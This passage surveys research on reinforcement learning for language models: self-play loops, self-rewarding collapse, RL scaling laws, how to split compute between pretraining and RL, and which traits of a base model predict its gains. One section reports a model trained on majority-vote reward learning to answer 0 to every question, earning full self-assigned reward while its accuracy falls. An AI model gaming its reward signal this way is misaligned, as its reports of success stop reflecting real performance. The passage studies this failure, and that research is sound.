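The reward is 0.875 for a task solved once in eight tries, 0.125 for one solved seven times, and zero for one solved always or never. Task difficulty can therefore rise with the model's ability, as in self-play in Go.

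Larger base models gained more from the loop. Among versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in code, the average score across coding and mathematics benchmarks rose by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The two larger models started with almost the same score, 40.2 and 40.1, so the difference in their gains could not have been predicted from their starting scores. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters started at 16.0 and gained only 3.2.

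Some of these gains may be easier to get than they look. The 14B model improved by 22.8 points in mathematics but only 3.6 in coding, although it had trained only on code. Base models often answer mathematics questions badly because they have had no post-training. On the same benchmarks, the general 7B Qwen base model scored 39.8, while its standard instruction-tuned version scored 46.7. Qi and colleagues tested two released Absolute Zero models, and both scored about 84% on GSM8K, compared with 90% for the standard instruction-tuned model.

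A computer can also supply the correct answers, which lets a model learn from problems it never solves. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) had Qwen3-4B write programs in Lua and predict each one's output four times. Programs it got wrong at least once went into a pool, along with their true output from the interpreter. Each round, Schröder trained a fresh copy of the base model on the whole pool, which grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. In earlier attempts that rewarded the model's own successes instead, its exam scores barely moved.

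On a new exam of 2,340 questions, average accuracy across four separate lines of models went from 8.3% to 8.7%, 13.8% and then 16.7% over successive rounds. Most of this gain didn't require repeated rounds, since the base model scored 14.6% after Schröder trained it once on 2,100 programs it had written itself. The remaining 2.1 points may be noise, as the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.6.

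Third-generation gains were inconsistent. In Schröder's first series, they did not hold within a single line of models, and in a later series they held in two of four lines. In the final series, the third generation improved in three of four lines on the new exam, but in only one or two on the original exam after Schröder accounted for similarity among questions built from the same template.

The final score is also low compared with what other changes could achieve. The untrained 4B model scored at least 47.3% on the exam when it could write out its reasoning first, and an untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 39.3% without written reasoning.

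### Self-written tasks with no outside check

R-Zero, a 2025 system, keeps the proposer and solver but replaces code execution with a majority vote. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) classes R-Zero as "ungrounded" self-play for this reason, and Absolute Zero as grounded. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on two Qwen3 base models and measured average scores in mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. The 4B model rose from 44.9 to 49.6 and the 8B model from 50.7 to 55.0, so the larger model gained slightly less. The scores peaked after two rounds and then fell.

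Their own system, J-Zero, trains a judge alongside the other two roles. The 4B model improved throughout the ten rounds they ran, reaching 54.4. J-Zero generated all its training tasks but still relied on outside judgment, because its judge started as an existing 8B reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data. With that judge frozen, the model still reached 52.7, a gain of 7.8 points compared with 9.5 when the judge was updated. Updating the judge mattered mainly after the third round, when the frozen version levelled off.

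Not all of these loops peak early. *MM-Zero* (2026), a loop for models that handle images as well as text, used no outside training data and was still improving in its fifth round.

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the model only a list of topics, such as "Abstract Algebra". The model writes a question with a worked solution, then solves the question again from scratch and also solves a paraphrase of it. If the answers disagree, the system discards the question. It also discards questions the model gets right on every try, since the model would learn little from them.

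Training uses two copies of the model. The student gets only the question and writes an answer. The teacher also gets the self-written solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's, so one bad batch can't change it much. A 2B version of Gemma 4 improved from 37.5% to 47.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but only to 38.1% without the averaging.

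That 10-point gain applies to answers given without written reasoning. Letting the model reason first raised its score to 69.9% before any self-training, and self-training then added only 1.2 points. On GSM8K, where the model always wrote out its reasoning, self-training added 8.2 points for the 2B model and 8.6 for the 4B one.

The method seems to tolerate bad labels unusually well. When the researchers replaced 75% of the self-written answers with wrong ones and turned off the filters, the 2B model still scored 40.8% on MMLU, above its starting point. Imitating the same corrupted answers lowered its score to 33.1%. But the model reached 40.6% when the teacher saw no solution, so the mostly wrong answers may have contributed nothing. Accuracy peaked after seven rounds and then stayed around 46% through round 20.

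### Collapse when agreement is the reward

A model trained for longer on its own majority vote can get much worse instead of levelling off. In the 47 + 85 example, seven of the 16 answers were 122 and four were the correct 132. Under RL with a majority-vote reward, each 122 gets an advantage of about +1.13, while each 132 gets −0.88, the same as any other answer that lost the vote. The update makes the correct answer rarer, so the next vote favors 122 even more.

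Eventually the model may stop answering the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science problems. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a rotating wheel. All its sampled answers agreed, so it got full reward each time.

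In runs like this, the self-assigned reward keeps rising while true accuracy falls. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to changes that push the model toward the same answer on many problems at once. A model that always answers 0 is an extreme case, since its answers agree on every problem. Removing the shared component of these changes from training prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

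Collapse was worse with more training problems and with base models that had higher entropy, meaning more spread-out outputs. An earlier study found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently corrupted with 512 or more. In the theory of Liu and colleagues, more questions per round should make a loop safer if the verifier is reliable, but in these self-rewarding loops they had the opposite effect. The base model can therefore also affect how long a self-rewarding loop can run before it does harm.

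Wrong majority votes do not always ruin training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in majority-vote rewards point in a common direction across a batch, because scattered errors can partly cancel. According to the paper, it remains unclear when training without labels works. Limited outside checking may help. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), adding true labels for selected problems substantially reduced collapse, at least when an idealised "oracle" rule chose the problems. Even then, a Phi-4-mini model could collapse when training had no penalty for drifting from its starting point.

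### Self-improvement against a larger model

Several of these experiments ran the same loop on models of two sizes, so they also show whether a smaller model can catch up with a larger one that hasn't been through the loop. The scores come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Loop and models | Outside check | Smaller model after | Larger model before | Larger model after |
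|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 14B | Python | 50.4 | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| J-Zero, Qwen3 4B and 8B | Reward model at the start | 54.4 | 50.7 | 58.6 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3 4B and 8B | None | 49.6 | 50.7 | 55.0 |
| On-Policy Self-Training, Gemma 4 2B and 4B, no written reasoning | None | 45.6 | 46.1 | 52.2 |
| The same, with written reasoning | None | 63.0 | 71.3 | 76.0 |
| Logic puzzles, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, own labels with revision | None | 42.2 | 47.5 | 52.8 |
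| Logic puzzles, one round | True labels | 46.6 | 47.5 | 53.6 |

In every row without an outside check, the smaller model finished below the larger one's starting score, twice by about a point or less. On the logic puzzles, one round with true labels left the 4B model just short of the 12B model's starting score. The second stage, on harder puzzles, took it past that score with true labels (53.3%) but not with its own labels (44.8%). Absolute Zero's win is less impressive because the 14B model had no advantage over the 7B one before training. When both models went through the same loop, the larger one finished ahead every time.

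## Scaling laws for reinforcement learning on weaker and stronger bases

The comparisons of smaller and larger models so far stopped after a limited amount of training, so they can't show whether the smaller model would have caught up with more. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate performance to compute, data or model size. For RL, they can estimate how much extra compute a weaker base would need to match a stronger one, and whether the weaker base's performance would level off first.

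### The curve of a single run

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL, mostly for mathematics. They fit an S-shaped curve to each run, with a starting pass rate, a ceiling, a midpoint (the compute at which the run has made half its possible gain) and an exponent $B$ that sets how steeply the curve climbs.

For an 8-billion-parameter model trained with ScaleRL, the paper's best procedure, the fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of about 2,500 GPU-hours and an exponent $B$ of 1.92. On this curve, the run had made 97% of its possible gain by 16,000 GPU-hours.

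They also ran ScaleRL on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Scout passed the 8B model's performance with one sixth of its RL compute. Scout's curve has a higher ceiling but rises more slowly, with a later midpoint and a lower $B$. The comparison leaves out pretraining compute, and the two models differ in design as well as size.

Changing the RL procedure also moved the ceiling when the base model stayed the same. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL divides one probability by the other, so small mismatches can distort the updates. Computing the network's last layer with more precise 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

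The precision fix mattered less once Khatri and colleagues had combined all their best choices in ScaleRL. They then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of the ceilings stayed within 0.02 of each other, which is about the margin of error, and the choices mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8B model, though it still hurt Scout.

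Two other changes did raise the 8B model's ceiling, at a price:

| Run | Fitted ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, ScaleRL | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 8B, longer answers allowed | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| 8B, larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Scout, ScaleRL | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Repairing a flawed procedure therefore added about as many points as switching to the larger base (9 versus 10). Improving a good procedure added about a third as many, and the improved runs took more than four times as long to reach their midpoints.

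These ceilings depend on which curve is fitted to the data. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours and tried to predict the second half of the run from the first. An S-shaped curve gave a ceiling of 0.645, close to where the run levelled off. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score.

### How learning speed changes with size

With only two bases, it is impossible to say how the curve changes as models grow. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained them on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the share of wrong answers, $L$, and related it to RL compute $C$ and model size $N$:

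$$\log L=-k(N)\log C+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

$E(N)$ sets the overall level of error, and $k(N)$ is the learning efficiency. Ten times the compute multiplies the errors by $10^{-k}$. Efficiency rises with size toward the limit $K_{\max}$, and a model with $N_0$ parameters has half that limit. One fit to the base models gives $K_{\max}=0.135$ and $N_0=13.1$ billion, which implies the following:

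| Model size | Efficiency $k$ | Errors removed by ten times the RL compute | Score after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.005 | 1% | 7.0% |
| 7B | 0.047 | 10% | 33.8% |
| 14B | 0.070 | 15% | 45.0% |
| 32B | 0.096 | 20% | 54.0% |
| 72B | 0.114 | 23% | 60.7% |

Larger models learn more efficiently, but with diminishing returns. Going from 7B to 32B doubles the share of errors removed, while going from 32B to 72B adds only three percentage points. An infinitely large model would remove 27% of errors. Early in training, the 32B model was ahead of the 72B model at equal compute, because a smaller model needs less compute per step and could therefore take more steps.

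The law can also be used to estimate how much RL compute the 7B model would need to match the 14B model's final score. It would have to cut its errors from 66.2% to 55.0%, which, with an efficiency of 0.047, takes about 50 times the RL compute. This is probably an underestimate, because Tan and colleagues had already trained the models until they stopped improving much. An alternative formula in their appendix includes a minimum error for each model size, and if it is right, the 7B model might never match the 14B model's score.

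Measuring progress by the reduction in errors makes weak models appear to learn slowly. A model that goes from 1% to 7% correct multiplies its success rate by seven but removes only 6% of its errors. The 0.5B model's very low efficiency comes partly from testing it on problems that are far too hard for it.

Base models of similar size can also respond differently to RL. Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B followed the same formula, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the optimisation process governs the scaling, not the architecture. But the fitted values differ between the families. Among instruction-tuned models, ten times the RL compute removes about 16% of errors for the 70B Llama and 21% for the 72B Qwen. The Llama model also scored about nine points lower. The families differ in their pretraining, which this experiment didn't vary.

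### Pretraining and RL in one equation

Shen and colleagues could vary the pretraining because their models were small and played chess. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human game records. The vocabulary had 81 tokens, and each move took four tokens. SFT then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In RL, the models solved puzzles with a single correct line of play, and got a reward only if every move was right.

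RL was too expensive to run on every model, so they used four sizes: 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. For each size, they took checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Before a run levels off, its score rises by roughly the same amount each time RL compute grows tenfold, so Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines and combined them into a joint law:

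$$R(C_{\text{RL}},N,T)=f(L_{\text{pt}})+g(N,T)\left(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $R$ is pass@1 on moderately hard puzzles, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss. $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the RL compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount, $10^{20}$.

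The first term, $f$, is the score a base reaches at the reference amount of RL compute. It depends only on the pretraining loss:

$$f(L_{\text{pt}})=0.031+129.85\,e^{-12.85L_{\text{pt}}}$$

By this formula, lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.48 raises the score from 0.24 to 0.30, and lowering it again to 0.46 raises the score to 0.38. The same reduction in loss raises the score more when the loss is already low, but it is also harder to achieve.

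In the second term, $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and the bracket counts how many tenfold steps a run is from the reference. A run with a tenth of the reference compute has a bracket of −1, so its predicted score is $f-g$. The gain itself depends on the base:

$$g=a+b\log_{10}T+c\log_{10}N$$

When Shen and colleagues refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time, $b$ ranged from 0.016 to 0.019 and $c$ from 0.004 to 0.014. The better base therefore extends its lead during RL, but slowly. With each tenfold increase in RL compute, a base pretrained on ten times as many tokens gains nearly two extra points, and a base with ten times as many parameters gains about one.

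Pretraining loss predicted the score after RL very well. Their rank correlation was −0.93 at $10^{16}$ FLOPs of RL compute and −0.99 at $10^{20}$ (−1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score). The gain per tenfold increase in RL compute was harder to predict, and its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining tokens was 0.84.

A base model's loss predicted its score after RL better than its score before RL. A fitted curve explained 98% of the variation in scores among bases at the reference RL compute, but only 70% just before RL began. This may help explain why models with nearly equal starting scores gained very different amounts in some of the earlier experiments.

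The smallest models were trained for long enough to estimate their ceilings. Across ten runs with 20-million-parameter models, the fitted ceiling ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, with higher ceilings for bases with lower pretraining loss. Model size and RL procedure were the same in every run, so better pretraining alone raised the ceiling by 35 points. The precision fix in Khatri and colleagues' work raised the ceiling by 9 points, but on a different task and from a base that was already strong.

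### How far the law can be trusted

To test the law, Shen and colleagues predicted each run from the other 35. The typical error was 1 point when they used the base's measured loss and 2 points when they estimated the loss from the base's size and number of tokens. When they predicted the runs with the largest model using only the runs with smaller models, the error was almost 5 points. That is a large error for a step from 200 to 680 million parameters, and current language models are far larger.

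A straight line also doesn't fit a run that is close to its performance ceiling. On the easiest puzzles, the larger and better-pretrained models gained less from extra RL compute because they had little room to improve. The finding that stronger bases improve faster holds only when the problems are hard enough for them.

RL does not necessarily follow a smooth scaling law. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained game-playing agents with no pretraining in two environments, Starpilot and Craftax. They gave the agents Elo ratings by comparing their scores on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, and the trend held at up to 100 times the compute used to fit it. But in Craftax, the best model size fell over part of the range as compute increased.

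Zheng and colleagues connect this to a known problem in RL, in which an agent mostly collects experience of what it already does well and is slow to learn anything else. They argue that scaling laws don't exist for every environment. Someone who fits a law over a short range could easily miss a bend like the one in Craftax.

A flaw in the chess experiments may also have made small models look worse than they are. The reasoning traces were longer than the games used in pretraining, so the researchers had meant to adjust how the network represents positions in a long text, but the adjustment wasn't applied during SFT. Correcting this improved scores after SFT, especially for the smaller models.

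Shen and colleagues also ran one test outside chess. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They then trained each checkpoint with SFT on worked solutions, followed by RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. As in chess, checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher at the same RL compute and improved faster. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to chess, but the test used only one model size, so loss and token count changed together and their effects can't be separated.

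### What a weaker base costs

Here is an example with invented numbers. After the same amount of RL, a weaker base scores 0.30 and a stronger one scores 0.40. The weaker base gains 0.08 from each tenfold increase in RL compute. To reach 0.40, it needs

$$\frac{0.40-0.30}{0.08}=1.25$$

tenfold increases, and $10^{1.25}$ is about 18. So it needs 18 times the RL compute to make up a difference of 10 points, if its ceiling is high enough.

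With 18 times the compute, the weaker base only reaches the stronger base's current level. If the stronger base also gets 18 times the compute and gains 0.09 from each tenfold increase, it will reach about 0.51, and the gap will have grown slightly.

Whether 18 times the RL compute is a lot depends on how much RL costs compared with pretraining. Suppose the weaker base took 100 units of compute to pretrain and the stronger one took 200:

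| Original RL compute | Total for the weaker base to reach 0.40 | Total for the stronger base to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 100 + 36 = **136** | 200 + 2 = 202 |
| 10 units | 100 + 180 = 280 | 200 + 10 = **210** |

When RL takes little compute relative to pretraining, it makes sense to keep the weaker base and train it for longer. When RL already uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, improving the base takes less additional compute. The two options take the same amount when the original RL run uses about 6 units. RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so multiplying it by 18 would have added compute equal to about 64% of pretraining.

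### Splitting a budget between pretraining and RL

In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues tested directly for the best split between pretraining and RL. For each total budget, they took checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, spent the rest of the budget on RL, and compared the results. With the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones.

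They then used the joint law to search over splits of compute between pretraining and RL that they hadn't tried. As the total budget grew, the best model size grew too, and the best share for RL rose from about 20% with a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% with a 680-million-parameter one, so pretraining should still get most of the budget. RL has too weak a base to work with at small budgets, but as the budget grows, further pretraining lowers the loss less, and RL becomes a better use of additional compute.

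The exact percentages matter less than the trend. Predicted scores barely change near the best split, so missing it by a few percentage points would lower the predicted score very little. The percentages may also be different for language, because extra training data lowered the loss much faster in chess than it does for text, which changes the value of more pretraining.

Counting in FLOPs probably understates how much processor time RL takes. By the usual estimate, generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, but the model has to generate tokens one after another, which makes poor use of the processors. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, 64 of the 80 processors generated answers and only 16 did the training. A developer with a fixed amount of processor time might therefore do better to give RL a smaller share of it than Shen and colleagues' figures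 suggest.

The best split between pretraining and RL also depends on how many attempts the model gets. RL barely improved pass@16 except in the smallest model, and sometimes lowered it slightly. A developer who can sample 16 answers and check them all should therefore put a larger share into pretraining than one who needs the first answer to be right.

### What RL changed in the chess models

Every chess position has a short list of legal moves, so we can see why the two measures differ. Shen and colleagues estimated the probability that a 50-million-parameter model assigned to each move before and after RL, averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning.

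They first tested whether RL had simply made the model more confident everywhere. If so, each new probability would be the old one raised to the same power above 1, then rescaled so that the total is 1. With a power of 2, for instance, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. After 750 training steps, the best single power was 1.35, so the model had become more confident on average. But this explained only 17% of the change in its move probabilities, and the best power varied widely between positions.

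They then sorted the positions by what had happened to the correct move. On easy puzzles, it was usually already among the model's top three moves, and RL made it more likely. On harder puzzles, two other changes became more common. In some positions, a correct move with a probability below 5% rose into the top three. In others, the correct move stayed outside the top three while RL strengthened the wrong move that the model had preferred from the start.

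This could explain why pass@1 rose and pass@16 didn't. Making a likely correct move more likely helps the first attempt but does little for 16 attempts, which would probably have included it anyway. Finding unlikely correct moves should help pass@16, but strengthening wrong moves works against it. A move with a probability of 4%, below the 5% threshold, still turns up at least once in 16 independent tries about 48% of the time, so repeated sampling could already find some of the moves that RL "discovered". This is relevant to the wider dispute over whether RL adds ability or only brings out what a model already has.

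The models' written reasoning improved in a similarly limited way. RL led them to consider more and better alternatives, but not to look further ahead. They still had trouble finding continuations more than five moves long.

### Spending a fixed RL budget

The gains from RL also depend on how developers allocate the compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *IsoCompute Playbook*, using three language models and about 120,000 GPU-hours. They treated the total number of sampled answers as the product of problems per batch, answers per problem and training steps, so raising one under a fixed total means lowering at least one of the others.

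As the budget grew, the best number of answers per problem rose and then levelled off. The point where it levelled off differed between base models, so a developer can't simply copy the setting from another model. The number of problems per batch mattered less, so long as it was large enough to keep training stable.

Cheng and colleagues found that the best number of answers to sample per problem was lower on hard problems than on easy ones when the goal was the highest average score. More attempts do make a correct answer more likely. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 8 attempts will include a correct answer about 8% of the time, and 128 attempts about 72% of the time. But with very large groups of answers, too much compute went to problems the model never solved, and it was better to take more training steps and learn from the problems it could sometimes solve. Larger groups did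 help when the goal was to solve each problem at least once in four tries.

Easy and hard problems also needed different training settings. Rewarding varied outputs and penalising the model for drifting from its starting point helped on easy problems but made training unstable on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues defined difficulty by how often the base model succeeded, so the same problems can be easy for a strong base and hard for a weak one. When a study uses one procedure for every base, as Tan and colleagues and Shen and colleagues mostly did, some of the weaker models' disadvantage may come from settings that didn't suit them.

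Developers can cut data more easily than compute. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and used fewer distinct problems, repeating each one more often. Up to 25 repetitions made no significant difference, but with 100 the models began to overfit. When Cheng and colleagues trained on 500 problems instead of 6,000, the model overfitted at the largest number of answers per problem, which had been the best setting with the full set.

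A developer can also use a fixed RL compute budget to train a larger model. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer answers and fewer updates. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters at equal compute. They found that the best size depended on how they divided the rest of the budget, and that no single division was best in all cases.

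Part of the compute budget may also go to the verifier. With the 3B model and simple rule-based rewards, training scores were often highest when about 72% of the compute went to updating the model. When a separate 7B model graded each step of the reasoning, the best share fell to about 44%, largely because the grader used so much compute. The stronger feedback didn't clearly produce a better model. On 500 test questions, the best run with the 7B grader scored 71.4% and the best run that checked only the final answer scored 70.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

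## Which properties of the base decide the gain

In the chess experiments, pretraining loss predicted a model's score after RL very well, but those models had all learned from the same kind of game records. Language models learn from very different mixtures of text, and two models of the same size with similar starting scores can gain very different amounts from the same loop. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared the base models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. (Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical RL, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

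### Habits of reasoning

Qwen's scores began rising quickly around step 30, when its answers became much longer. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count four habits in the written reasoning: checking results (verification), abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Even before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. RL can only strengthen behaviours that appear in successful attempts, so it can't reinforce backtracking in a model that never backtracks. A larger model doesn't necessarily have the habit either. Llama 3.1 70B showed more of these behaviours than the 3B Llama, but it still rarely backtracked.

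Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so the researchers tested the explanation by changing Llama. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed chosen habits, fine-tuned Llama on them, and repeated the RL. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. When the fine-tuning examples instead had empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens padded to the same length, Llama still scored 30% to 35% after RL, so longer answers alone weren't enough. Solutions with the right habits but wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones. When the examples showed all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

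The wrong-answer result suggests that Claude's way of working helped Llama more than Claude's solutions did. But all these examples came from Countdown, the game used in the RL. As a more general remedy, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages filtered to contain more of the useful habits. Llama then improved under RL much as Qwen had.

### Answer formats from pretraining

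Qwen's developers haven't disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in its pretraining data, so it is hard to say where its habits came from. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models on open datasets. They used mathematical documents and up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, in different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary prose, so the format of a model's answer shows which dataset it resembles.

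RL on GSM8K questions quickly pushed each model toward a single format. A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within one pass through the questions, and its accuracy rose most during the switch. By the end of training, pass@64 had fallen slightly. A stronger penalty for drifting from the base preserved some prose answers and kept pass@64 stable, and pass@1 was about the same.

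RL usually moved a model to the format that had been most accurate in its base. One exception came from a pair of base models trained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, one with four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 and the other with eight. Before RL, the four-pass model gave 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and RL moved it to TinyGSM's. The eight-pass model started with similar proportions, and its TinyGSM-style answers were also the more accurate ones, but RL moved it to OpenMathInstruct1's format and it finished with a lower score.

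Model size also affected which format came to dominate. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three collections converged on prose, even though prose had been its rarest format and TinyGSM's code its most accurate.

The pretraining mix also affected how well the gains carried over to harder problems. Zhao and colleagues ran RL on GSM8K questions and then tested their 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

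| Solved problems in pretraining | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| All three | 33.4 | 43.8 |

The models whose training data included OpenMathInstruct2 gained about 10 points, and the others gained 4 or 5. However, the model trained on TinyGSM alone had the largest increase in its ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which roughly doubled. The ratio for the models with OpenMathInstruct2 rose by about half.

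### Better data or more parameters

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early in pretraining a model can benefit from RL, and whether more parameters or more relevant data would increase the benefit. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and ran RL on checkpoints saved along the way.

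RL raised the model's GSM8K score from about 2% to 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. Under a standard rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, a model this size would get about 20 billion. The model scored the initial 2% with eight worked examples in the prompt, which should have helped it with the answer format, so learning the format probably explains only part of the gain.

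The 18% comes from a successful run. For some checkpoints with 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining, RL failed with some random seeds. In a failed run at 4 billion tokens, the training reward rose almost exactly as it did in the successful one, but on held-out questions the model earned only the partial reward for correct formatting, and its pass@32 got worse. The problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens. A single run could therefore be misleading about whether an early checkpoint is ready for RL.

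From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL on GSM8K, even though SFT used one written solution per problem and RL used only the final answer. With all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1.

RL alone did worse on MATH, where it trailed SFT followed by RL at every stage of pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways to improve the base. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens, and retrained the 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics. The larger model scored higher before and after RL but gained no more from RL than the smaller one. The extra mathematics made the gain from RL much larger and narrowed the gap to SFT followed by RL.

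Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger model needed more than three times as much compute as the one with extra mathematics. However, the extra data included solutions to MATH-style problems, which prepared that model for this test in particular. The result for size fits the joint chess law, which predicts that quadrupling the parameters would add less than one point to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

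Drawing more samples did not make up for a weaker base. In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter model either 5 or 64 attempts per problem during RL. On both easy and hard training sets, the two settings reached about the same final score, and 5 attempts usually reached it with less compute.

### Partly competent bases

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) measured more exactly how much a base needs to know. The researchers trained 100-million-parameter models only on computer-generated arithmetic word problems, so they knew everything the models had seen. They measured difficulty by the number of operations a problem required and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

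Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On new problems in that range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points if it trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations. The base usually failed at these but could solve some of them within 128 tries. RL did not produce this gain when it trained on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which the base almost never solved.

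They also varied how much of the pretraining data came from a particular setting. Pretraining included problems of every length in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in a second setting, such as teachers in a school. RL then trained the model on problems of every length in both settings. When the simple problems from the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model did not learn to solve longer problems in that setting. When they made up 1%, it learned to solve even problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

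One percent of this pretraining set is about 100 million tokens, so the base needed a fair amount of training on the simple problems but none on the long ones in that setting. The 1% threshold may be quite different for real text, where a setting has no clear boundary and a skill can appear under many names.

### When a higher starting score is misleading

Developers often run RL on whichever fine-tuned model has the best test scores. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) used more than a million GPU-hours to test this practice on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

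Repeating SFT examples can raise a model's score before RL without raising its score after RL. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's score before RL kept improving through four passes over its SFT data, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. For Qwen3-4B, SFT greatly raised the score before RL but lowered the score after it. A Mistral model fine-tuned on the shortest solutions improved faster than one trained on a random selection, probably because short solutions resembled what it already wrote, but its score after RL was significantly lower.

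Average accuracy is a poor measure of how many problems a model can sometimes solve. In an extreme, invented example, model A always solves 40% of problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem on 30% of attempts. A has the higher pass@1, but RL gives it no learning signal because all its attempts at any given problem get the same reward. B gets a useful mixture of right and wrong answers on nearly every problem. Kang and colleagues found that pass@k at large k predicted the score after RL much better than the score before RL did. The loss on held-out solutions, which rises when a model begins to memorise its training examples, was also a much better predictor. Using these two measures instead of the score before RL raised $R^2$ by up to 0.5.

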